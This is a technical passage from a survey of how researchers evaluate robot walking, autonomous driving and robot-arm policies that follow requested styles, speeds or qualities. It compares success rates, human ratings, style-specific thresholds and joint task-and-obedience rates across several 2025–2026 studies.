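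Researchers can report drift alongside success. Let $U_i$ be the attributes that the user of trial $i$ did not ask to change, $\tau_i^0$ the first behaviour shown and $\tau_i$ the last. The largest unrequested change is

$$d_i = \max_{k \in U_i} \big|m_k(\tau_i) - m_k(\tau_i^0)\big|.$$

If the owner asks for softer steps and torso height falls from 0.70 to 0.45 while speed falls from 0.60 to 0.52, then $d_i = 0.25$. Some drift is unavoidable, since a softer walk may have to be slower. Researchers can judge $d_i$ by comparing it with the smallest drift among the behaviours in a pool that reach the same target.

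Counting falls and collisions separately is better than averaging them, because a smooth ride does not make up for a crash. Builders who choose from a pool can remove rollouts with falls or collisions before any user sees them. A newly trained policy cannot be screened this way in advance, and each run may differ from the last, so the final policy needs many test runs. If a cab collides in one lane change out of 100, there is an 82% chance that 20 test runs will contain no collision. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

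## Driving styles: measured motion, human ratings and style-specific thresholds

Side effects are harder to separate from style in driving than in walking. If a robot falls over while trying to walk softly, the fall is clearly a side effect, but the gap a car leaves to other traffic is both part of its driving style and its margin against a crash. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tried to make cars drive in a requested style, and each tested the result differently. None counted the corrections a user would need, so they are relevant to defining success but not to average feedback.

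### Distance from an aggressive reference drive

In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to drive more aggressively. The planner takes in camera images, laser scans and the car's recent motion, and proposes several paths for the next four seconds. The team first trained it on ordinary driving, then fine-tuned it on clips of aggressive human driving, once by supervised learning and once by reinforcement learning.

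Researchers usually score such a planner by how far its path lies from the human driver's. Li and colleagues found that these distance errors do not reflect an aggressive style well, because they are not clearly related to whether the car overtakes. In an invented example, a cyclist is 31 metres down the road after four seconds, and the human driver has overtaken and reached 36 metres. A plan that overtakes faster and reaches 48 metres has a final error of 12 metres, while a plan that stays behind the cyclist and reaches 26 metres has a smaller error of 10 metres.

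The team therefore asked five professional annotators to compare paths on 199 clips. For each clip, the annotators saw a path from the original planner and one from a fine-tuned planner, without knowing which was which. They chose the one that better fitted the aggressive style or called the two equal.

| Planner | Distance error, mean of all its paths | Distance error, best of its paths | Judged at least as good as the original |
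|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.49 | 0.77 | – |
| Supervised learning | 1.25 | 0.73 | 65% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.12 | 0.88 | 75% |

The reinforcement-learning planner has the largest error of the three when each is measured by its best path, yet the annotators rated it highest. Ranking the planners by mean error matches the annotators' order. This is partly to be expected, because the reinforcement-learning reward was closeness to the human's path. Distance can evidently guide a planner towards a style over thousands of examples and still be a misleading measure of a single manoeuvre.

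The choice of clips limits how far the human ratings generalise. Li and colleagues hand-picked the 199 clips because the original planner had departed significantly from the expected style on them. Almost any change has a good chance of helping on such clips, and the annotators did not judge the clips that the original had handled well, which fine-tuning could have made worse. If the 199 came from the 317 test clips of aggressive driving, the 75% could correspond to between 47% and 84% over the full set.

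"At least as good" includes ties, so a planner identical to the original would score 100%. The 75% means that annotators preferred the original in a quarter of cases, but it does not show how often they preferred the new planner.

*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) summarises driving behaviour as style vectors and measures how far the distribution of the car's vectors is from the distribution of a particular driver's vectors, rather than comparing single paths.

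### Thresholds that change with the requested style

Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *StyleDrive*, labelled nearly 30,000 recorded scenes as aggressive, normal or conservative and built a benchmark from them. They started from the driving score of NAVSIM, a simulator that replays recorded traffic. The score covers collisions, staying on the road, comfort, progress and time to collision, which is how soon the car would hit another road user on its predicted course. Hao and colleagues kept the first two checks the same for everyone and adjusted the other three. Two of the adjustments are changes of threshold:

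| Requested style | Comfort limits on acceleration and jerk | Shortest acceptable time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 20% lower | 1.2 seconds |
| Normal | unchanged | 1.0 second |
| Aggressive | 20% higher | 0.8 seconds |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which a passenger feels as a jolt.

For progress, they compare the distance $d$ that the car covers in four seconds with the distance $d_h$ that the human driver covered in the same scene:

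$$\text{progress score} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - 1.2\left(\frac{d - d_h}{c}\right)^2\right).$$

The constant $c$ is between 3 and 7 metres and grows with the distance the human covered. If the human covered 30 metres, $c$ is 6 metres, and a car that covers 27 or 33 metres scores 0.70.

A single comfort limit unfairly penalises a car for brisk driving that its rider asked for, and style-specific limits fix this. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) gives the standard limit on sideways acceleration as 4.89 metres per second squared. Lowering it by 20% gives 3.91 for a conservative request, and raising it by 20% gives 5.87 for an aggressive one. A lane change that peaks at 5.2 would then count as comfortable only if the rider had asked for aggressive driving. The original comfort check gave three style-aware planners the same score, while the adjusted check separated them by at most 0.59 points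 out of 100.

A drawback of style-specific thresholds is that the evaluator decides how much discomfort and risk each style permits. The same drive can go from failing to passing if someone relabels the requested style. The steps of 20% and 0.2 seconds, like the tolerances in the four-task experiment, would be easier to defend if they were based on people's judgements.

The thresholds also work in only one direction, so a very gentle drive easily meets the aggressive limits. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not penalise overly safe or smooth driving. Their best planner scored 84.10 when given the correct style for each scene and 83.90 when told to drive conservatively everywhere. The same planner scored 79.33 without any style input, so nearly all of the improvement remains when the conservative style is used regardless of the scene's label. The gain may come from training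 with the labels, or from the layers added to the network to handle them.

The labels may also partly reflect the scene rather than the driver's style. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, found that the median speed in scenes labelled conservative was 0.45 metres per second, and that the car was nearly stationary in 77.5% of them. A driver stuck in a queue would therefore look conservative. After they accounted for the type of scene, the labels explained only about 4% more of the variation in how harshly people drove.

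### Motion measured as preferences change

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) let the rider set weights for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. A single policy drives in CARLA, a simulator of city traffic, and adapts to new weights without retraining.

To test how the weights affected driving, the researchers set one weight at a time to six levels from 0 to 1 and drew the others at random. They ran 20 episodes per level for each of the four weights, or 480 in total. More weight on speed raised the average speed, more weight on comfort lowered speed and jerk, and more weight on aggressiveness raised acceleration and jerk. Each of these differences between the lowest and highest weight had a p-value below 0.001. In one right turn, sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 metres per second squared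 with all the weight on aggressiveness, compared with about 0.9 with all of it on comfort.

These trends are good evidence that the weights steer the car in the intended directions. They cannot give a success rate, because a weight of 0.7 on comfort does not specify how much jerk the rider will accept. As with the walker's softness, training and testing also rely on much the same quantities (acceleration for aggressiveness and jerk for comfort), and nobody rated the rides.

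Surmann and colleagues also report an angle between the rider's preferences and the values from the critic. The critic is a network, used in training, that predicts how much reward the car will go on to collect for each objective. If $\omega$ is the list of preference weights and $Q$ is the list of predictions, the angle is

$$\theta = \arccos\frac{\omega \cdot Q}{\|\omega\|\,\|Q\|}.$$

Suppose a rider gives comfort a weight of 0.8 and speed 0.2, and the critic predicts rewards of 8 and 2. The weights and predictions are in the same proportion, so the angle between them is 0°. If the critic is wrong and the actual rewards are 1 for comfort and 6 for speed, an angle calculated from those would be about 66°. The reported angle is still 0° because the formula uses only the predictions. It therefore shows whether the critic's predictions reflect the rider's priorities, but not whether the car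 drives accordingly.

In the paper's own results, two versions of the system with different image-processing networks had almost identical angles of 11.30° and 11.33°, but the first completed 57% of its routes on average and the second 33%. Their driving scores, which combine route completion with penalties for collisions and other infractions, were 42 and 19 out of 100. Training also penalises a closely related angle, so a small value partly reflects successful optimisation. The angle is still useful for finding faults, since a large one suggests that the critic has not learned to represent the preference.

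### Driving metrics and ratings out of ten

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined measured motion with human ratings in *Drive My Way*. Their system takes instructions in ordinary language, such as "I'm in a hurry", and they tested it on Bench2Drive, a set of difficult CARLA routes. As expected, when the instructions changed from conservative to aggressive, average speed rose from 6.18 to 7.72 metres per second, and headway, the average distance to other traffic, fell from 30.05 to 26.37 metres.

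The comfort score fell from 34.62 to 21.62, which also looks right but is harder to interpret. In *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues showed that Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still. The benchmark divides each drive into one-second segments, and a stationary car passes every one. Across eight driving models, the correlation between comfort and time spent stationary was 0.97. It dropped to 0.06 when the researchers corrected several errors and scored comfort by distance travelled. With conservative instructions, the *Drive My Way* car often waits behind obstacles, and its average travel time was 47 seconds instead of 27, so some of its higher comfort score may come from waiting.

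Five people watched short clips of four kinds of traffic situation and rated each clip from 0 to 10 on how well the car followed the instruction, on efficiency, comfort and smoothness, and on perceived safety. Wang and colleagues report one combined figure per rater and clip type. Averaged over all 60 figures, their system scored 8.4, a version of *StyleDrive*'s approach scored 7.7, and SimLingo, the driving model that *Drive My Way* builds on, scored 6.9.

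All five raters ranked *Drive My Way* first for every situation and style. But with only five raters, even a unanimous preference between two systems has a p-value of 0.06 if each rater counts once, and showing the same people more clips would not lower it.

The combined figure also doesn't show how the raters disagreed. For overtaking, two raters gave the conservative drives 9.1 and 8.8 and the aggressive ones 7.4 and 7.2. Two others gave the conservative drives 7.7 and 7.6 and the aggressive ones 9.3 and 9.2. The same split appears in all four situations. Such consistent preferences would be odd if the raters had judged only whether the car followed its instruction. They may have been rating the style they would like to ride in, or some may have given more weight to safety. Publishing the three scores separately would help distinguish these explanations.

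Wang and colleagues also tested whether the car could imitate particular people. They grouped drivers by their past driving and checked whether each simulated drive fell into the same group as the driver it imitated. For four drivers, it did on 83% to 92% of routes, compared with 25% to 58% for the method of Surmann and colleagues. This measure requires no raters, but a drive can fall into the right group without closely matching the individual.

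### When the requested style is less safe

*Drive My Way* succeeded on 67.4% of routes with aggressive instructions and 71.6% with conservative ones. If the test used all 220 Bench2Drive routes, that gap is smaller than one standard error, so it is weak evidence by itself that aggressive instructions reduce success. Such an effect would not be surprising, though, because the training reward accepts a shorter time to collision when the instruction is aggressive. For one driver's profile, adding an aggressive instruction in emergency-braking scenes lowered the driving score from 95.1 to 84.0.

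Wang and colleagues also trained a version in which the balance between safety, efficiency and comfort stayed fixed. Its success rate was 71% for both styles, but it avoided the conflict largely by driving in nearly the same way whatever the rider said. Its average speeds for the two styles differed by only 0.11 metres per second.

Before measuring style, Zheng and colleagues discard any path that fails checks on collisions, staying on the road, time to collision or progress, so a dangerous drive cannot earn a good style score. They then compare the remaining paths with human driving on two scales, one for harshness and one for closeness to other road users.

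Measuring harshness and closeness separately also mattered. On about 12,000 scenes, the gentlest of Zheng and colleagues' six styles was almost exactly as harsh as the human drivers, but all six left less room than the humans did. They call the closeness scale preliminary because most of the scenes involve little interaction with other traffic. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a smooth ride is safe.

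### One lane change under each measure

Suppose a rider in the cab from the four-task experiment asks only about steering, not about the distance to the following car. The target sharpness is 0.60 with a tolerance of 0.10. The cab changes lanes at 0.62, with a peak sideways acceleration of 4.5 metres per second squared, so the steering is a success. But the next car in the new lane is 8 metres behind and travelling 9 metres per second faster. If neither vehicle changes speed, they will collide in $8/9 \approx 0.9$ seconds.

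| Measure | Would it record the small gap? |
|---|---|
| Success rate for steering alone | No |
| Distance from a human's path | No, if the human cut in at the same place |
| Annotators' choice of the more aggressive path | Perhaps, but the small gap could count in its favour |
| *StyleDrive* comfort limits | No. The drive fails for a conservative request, but because of its sideways acceleration |
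| *StyleDrive* time to collision | Yes for conservative and normal requests, no for aggressive ones |
| Speed, acceleration and jerk | No |
| Angle between preferences and critic | No |
| *Drive My Way* headway | No, if it measures the distance to the car ahead |
| *Drive My Way* ratings | Probably, through perceived safety |
| Safety checks of Zheng and colleagues | Yes, and the drive gets no style score |

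If the combined rating is an average, it can hide a low safety score. A drive rated 9 for following the instruction, 9 for comfort and 4 for safety averages 7.3, the same as an unremarkable drive rated 7, 7 and 8.

*StyleDrive*'s time-to-collision check is the only measure in the table whose result for the gap changes with the requested style, and its threshold is lowest for aggressive driving. A rider who asks for that style may want quick steering without agreeing to a near miss. Evaluators could let comfort limits vary with the style and still set one minimum time to collision for everybody. A cautious rider could ask for more than the minimum, but no request could lower it. With a minimum of 1.0 second, this lane change would fail in every style.

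## Robot arms told how fast or how strongly to act

A robot arm that moves as requested still has to finish its task. An arm told to hurry might move quickly but drop the cup, which would score well on speed alone. It might also ignore the request and set the cup down safely, which would score well on task success alone.

Four systems steer policies that control robot arms. *FreeSpeed* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) takes a speed as its command. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (Chan and Kao, 2026), a user pushes the arm in one of six directions. *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the policy's internal signals by a chosen strength. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (Kang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) lets the user request a level of qualities such as speed and smoothness.

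| Study | Command | Task success reported | Obedience reported | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Speed, 0.2 to 4 times normal | Yes | Yes, as the speed achieved | 20 per task and speed on a real arm, 50 in simulation |
| Chan and Kao | Direction | Yes | Yes, as a steering intent rate | Not stated for the intent rate |
| Lei and colleagues | Steering strength | Yes | No | 150 per task over three seeds in simulation, 50 per task on a real arm |
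| Kang and colleagues | Level of one to six qualities | Yes | Partly, as average quality over successes | 300 per round of training in simulation, three seeds |

Lei and colleagues use seeds to vary the test runs of one finished policy, while Kang and colleagues repeat the whole training procedure with each seed. Only Kang and colleagues' results therefore include the variation between training runs.

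### Success at the wrong speed

The policies in these studies output a short run of movements at a time, called an action chunk. FreeSpeed leaves the policy unchanged and edits each chunk before the arm carries it out. At a command of 2×, it keeps every other movement and then lengthens the ones that remain. The amount depends on how straight the planned path is. If $\theta$ is the sharpest turn between neighbouring movements in the chunk, the program multiplies their length by

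$$f = f_c + (f_s - f_c)\,e^{-50(1-\cos\theta)}.$$

At 2×, $f_s = 1.8$ and $f_c = 1$. Movements in a straight chunk become 1.8 times as long, but a 10° turn reduces the factor to about 1.37 and a 20° turn reduces it to about 1.04. In the demonstrations Hu and colleagues examined, turns were most common during grasping and placing, when a long step is most likely to spoil the task.

The FreeSpeed tests used four real tasks: putting a peach on a plate, dropping a tennis ball into a can, stacking cubes and pouring almonds. The speed achieved is the unmodified policy's average number of steps to finish divided by the average at the new setting, counting only successful trials for both. Plain resampling, the comparison method, skips or splits movements without allowing for turns.

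| Command | FreeSpeed: success, speed achieved | Plain resampling: success, speed achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2× | 90.0%, 0.40× | 55.0%, 0.25× |
| 0.3× | 93.8%, 0.47× | 66.2%, 0.37× |
| 0.5× | 96.2%, 0.68× | 82.5%, 0.57× |
| 2× | 97.5%, 1.44× | 77.5%, 1.69× |
| 3× | 95.0%, 1.62× | 38.8%, 1.93× |
| 4× | 91.2%, 1.75× | 11.2%, 2.18× |

When commanded to run an arm at four times its normal speed, FreeSpeed ran it at 1.75 times. Its success rate was almost as high as the unmodified policy's 93.8%, so the shortfall in speed can't be seen from the success rates alone. If obeying means coming within 25% of the commanded speed, a trial at 4× has to reach at least 3×. The averages for the four tasks ranged from 1.60× to 1.97×, so probably almost none of the successful trials obeyed.

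When told to move at 0.2× speed, the arm using plain resampling moved at 0.25× but failed in 45% of trials. With FreeSpeed, it failed in 10% of trials but moved twice as fast as the user had asked.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that FreeSpeed cannot reach every requested speed. It approaches the target when the movement allows, which suits a user who wants the arm to go as fast as it safely can, but would not suit one who needs the arm to keep pace with another machine.

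Plain resampling's 2.18× comes entirely from pouring almonds, the only one of the four tasks it completed at 4×. FreeSpeed reached 1.66× on that task, so the speed gap is larger there (0.52) than in the table (0.43). Limiting a comparison to tasks both methods completed therefore does not always help the more reliable method.

Counting steps also mixes speed with clumsiness, so an arm that moves fast but fumbles can get the same score as one that moves slowly and grasps the object at once. In *TempoVLA*, Jing, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to accept a speed as part of its instruction. At a command of 2× in simulation, the policy succeeded in 88.4% of trials, but its actual speed-up was only 1.56×. They attribute part of the shortfall to the extra steps needed to correct a poor first attempt.

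*TempoBridge* (2026) avoids this by measuring the speed of the arm's tool during the middle half of each movement. On a real arm, its system and the comparison policy succeeded at nearly the same rate, in 60 of 67 attempts and 60 of 66 respectively. But the system moved faster for "quickly" than for "slowly" on all three tasks, while the comparison policy's speed changed by a smaller amount and less consistently.

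### Whether the arm picks the right block

Chan and Kao steer π0-FAST, a model that outputs each action chunk as a string of tokens, typically 8 to 36. The early tokens set the general direction of the movement and the later ones refine it. When a user presses the key for "left", a program works out the joint speeds that would move the arm left and converts them into tokens. It puts the first few at the start of the string, and the model generates the rest using its camera images and written instruction.

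Chan and Kao tested whether the robot followed steering commands by placing four blocks around a bowl and telling it to put "the block" in the bowl without saying which. The steering intent rate is the share of trials in which the robot picked the block on the commanded side. If the commands are spread evenly over the four sides, a robot unaffected by them scores 0.25.

| Measure | 1 token inserted | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 6 tokens |
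|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering intent rate | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Path efficiency | 0.724 | 0.663 | 0.602 | 0.564 |

Path efficiency is the straight-line distance divided by the distance the arm travelled. Larger insertions made the arm overshoot because they left less of the movement for the model to plan.

If all four settings had the same number of trials, 16 is the smallest number that fits both 0.38 and 0.94. With 16 trials, the drop from 1.00 to 0.94 is one miss, and a robot that ignored its commands would score 0.38 or higher about 19% of the time. One token may therefore not steer the arm at all.

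Chan and Kao then inserted two tokens at later positions in the string. The robot still put a block in the bowl, but less often the block the user wanted. Task success alone would not have shown this loss of control.

The definition of the intent rate is slightly unclear. In the main text, the robot must pick up the right block and place it, but in the appendix it only has to pick the block up. Under the stricter definition, the rate combines obedience with task success.

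In another test, the unsteered model always chose the wrong object for two of four written instructions. Steering corrected both errors, with the user supplying fewer than a quarter of the tokens. This share is the closest measure to average feedback in any of the four studies.

Seven people also used the system on two household tasks, where Chan and Kao measured the outcome but not whether the robot followed each key press. Success at putting a banana in a drawer and closing it rose from 10.0% without steering to 72.5% with it. Average progress at swapping two sponges, where each of three moves earned a third of the credit, rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. The unsteered model completed no swaps. An incomplete swap loses between a third and all of its credit, so the 93.8% average means that people steering the model completed between 81% and 94% of them.

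### Steering strength against success

RoboIRS has no quality for the user to request. It tries to improve a policy on tasks that the policy completes only some of the time, for example after someone has moved the objects. For each task, Lei and colleagues recorded the network's internal signals during up to ten successful and ten failed rollouts, and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's weights form a direction $v$. In new rollouts, the program adds or subtracts some of this direction at selected points in the network, where the signal is $r$:

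$$r_{\text{steered}} = r \pm \alpha\,\frac{\|r\|}{\|v\|}\,v.$$

A strength of $\alpha = 0.10$ changes the signal by a tenth of its length. Lei and colleagues tried five strengths from 0.03 to 0.20 and found three typical patterns. As strength increased, success kept rising on some tasks, kept falling on some, and rose at moderate strengths before falling on others.

They suggest that a task needs a certain level of whatever the direction represents. Adding more helps a policy that has too little but hurts one that has too much, so when success falls steadily they try the opposite sign. Success would rise and then fall if a moderate push reached the right level and a stronger one overshot it. A strong push might also produce signals that the rest of the network cannot handle. The steady rise may be the start of the same curve, since the tests stopped at 0.20.

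The curve for any single task is uncertain, because each strength had only 20 rollouts with one seed. If the true success rate were 50% at all five strengths, the best and worst results would still typically differ by about 26 percentage points.

The main results are more reliable, because Lei and colleagues tested the chosen strength for each task in 150 rollouts. Average success over 15 simulated tasks rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, and success improved on 12 of them. On a real arm, successes in 50 attempts rose from 12 to 22 for removing a memory module from a motherboard, and from 6 to 16 for unplugging a USB connector. When the two real-arm tasks are pooled, a gap this large would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.003).

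Task success is a suitable measure here because the user only wants the task done. The strength setting cannot serve as an attribute because its effect depends on why the policy fails. For example, one steering direction came from a task in which the policy confused alphabet soup with butter. When Lei and colleagues applied it to a version in which the policy confused the soup with salad dressing, success was 46%, compared with about 59% without steering.

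FreeSpeed's results also show that pushing for more speed can reduce success. On three simulated tasks with a commanded speed of 2×, Hu and colleagues replaced the turn-dependent factor with a constant one. Raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the speed achieved from 1.14× to 1.42× but reduced success from 97% to 89%. At 2.0, success fell to 42%, and the successful trials were no faster, at 1.38×.

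### Requests for two to six qualities

Kang and colleagues score every successful demonstration with a formula, such as counting the steps to measure speed. They sort the scores into four equal groups and train a policy that takes the group as an input. The policy then attempts the task when asked for the best group. They add its successful attempts to the data, regroup everything by measured score, and train a new policy from scratch. The standard for the best group rises as better attempts accumulate.

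The policies respond to these requests. On Square, a simulated task in which an arm fits a nut over a peg, the first policy took 194 steps on average when asked for the fastest group and 308 when asked for the slowest. The groups stayed in the right order in every later round.

A narrower request lowers the success rate. With 32 groups instead of four, the top group covers only the fastest 3% of the data. The final policy's successful attempts dropped from 139 steps to 112, but its success rate fell from 70.3% to 28.1%. If each failure counts as the full 400 steps allowed, the policy with 32 groups takes about 1,135 steps per success, compared with about 308 for the policy with four.

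Kang and colleagues tested commands that combined fast or slow movement with high or low lift, the difference between the arm's highest and lowest points. They trained a separate policy for each of the four combinations, over ten rounds with three seeds. Speed and lift both ended within a few percent of the levels reached by policies trained for only one of them.

However, the slow commands had a lower success rate. The quality averages include only successful attempts, so they would not reflect a conflict that made the arm fail. Because each combination had its own policy, the test does not show that one policy can switch between all four.

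In the six-attribute test, the robot arms were told to act at the best level of all six attributes at once, on four other simulated tasks. When lifting a pot, stacking blocks and handing over an object, the final policies improved on the initial ones in every attribute. Success at stacking also rose, from 46% to 79%.

This is weaker evidence against trade-offs than it seems. After a preliminary run with eight attributes, Kang and colleagues dropped two for each task because they were redundant, hardly varied or conflicted with something else. For the handover, they dropped completion time because it conflicted with smoothness, so the final test left out a known trade-off. Several of the remaining attributes measure path length or jerkiness, and a shorter, calmer movement can improve both.

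### Quality averages at unequal success rates

Chan and Kao's path efficiency and Kang and colleagues' quality scores both cover successful rollouts only, so a method can look better by failing on the hard ones, as with average feedback. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, give a clear example from a simulated task of handing over a microphone, with 50 attempts per policy:

| Success rate | Efficiency, successes only | Efficiency, all attempts |
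|---|---|---|
| 44% | 94.9 | 66.0 |
| 98% | 88.4 | 88.1 |
| 100% | 84.5 | 84.2 |

The policy that failed most often looks the most efficient until the failures count, with partial credit for progress.

In the token experiment, the path efficiency of 0.724 with one token comes from the minority of trials in which the arm went the right way, perhaps because it was already heading there. The comparison between two and four tokens is fairer because both had an intent rate of 1.00. Efficiency still fell from 0.663 to 0.602, so the selection of trials does not explain the whole decline.

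Sometimes the published figures can limit how much selection matters. On Square, Kang and colleagues' method averaged 120.3 steps with 82.2% success, while EXPO, a reinforcement-learning method, averaged 162.5 steps with 96.0% success. Suppose that EXPO succeeds from every starting position where their method does, plus another 13.8%, and that each extra success takes the full 400 steps. On the shared positions, EXPO would average

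$$\frac{0.960 \times 162.5 - 0.138 \times 400}{0.822} \approx 123 \text{ steps}.$$

Even in this extreme case, EXPO would be slightly slower, so Kang and colleagues' method is probably faster, though it fails more than four times as often.

A more direct remedy is to compare only the trials that both methods complete from the same starting position. Hu and colleagues calculate speed this way in simulation, pairing each method with the unmodified policy. On ten tasks at 2×, plain resampling achieved 1.48× and FreeSpeed 1.35×. But these figures cover different trials, because plain resampling succeeded in 61% and FreeSpeed in 89%. Comparing the two methods with each other would require using only the trials that all three policies completed, and the result would apply only to starting positions easy enough for all three.

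### The joint rate of task done and command obeyed

The joint rate uses every trial. Let $s_i = 1$ if the robot finishes the task in trial $i$, and $c_i = 1$ if its behaviour is within the tolerance of the command on every requested attribute. Otherwise each is 0. Then

$$\text{joint rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i c_i.$$

A failed trial counts as zero, so nobody has to decide how fast an arm was moving when it dropped the cup. In an invented example, two arms each carry a cup 20 times at a command of 2×, with a tolerance of 0.3 either way:

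| | Done at the right speed | Done at the wrong speed | Not done | Success rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Arm B | 11 | 1 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Arm A has the higher success rate and Arm B the higher joint rate, although 20 trials are far too few to confirm a gap of 0.10. A user with fragile cups would still choose Arm A, because when it fails, it usually still delivers the cup, but at the wrong speed, while Arm B usually doesn't deliver it at all. The joint rate counts these failures equally, so researchers should publish all three counts alongside the joint rate.

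Researchers also have to record, for each trial, whether the arm finished the task and whether it obeyed the instruction, because separate totals don't determine how often it did both. If an arm finishes the task in 70% of its trials and obeys in 60%, it could do both in anywhere from 30% to 60% of them.

Hu and colleagues instead multiply the success rate by the speed achieved. They use this score only at a command of 2×, where faster is better up to a point. It would not work for slow commands, because it does not include the speed requested. At 0.2×, an arm that obeyed exactly and never failed would score 0.20, while FreeSpeed would score higher, at $0.90 \times 0.40 = 0.36$, despite moving twice as fast as requested.
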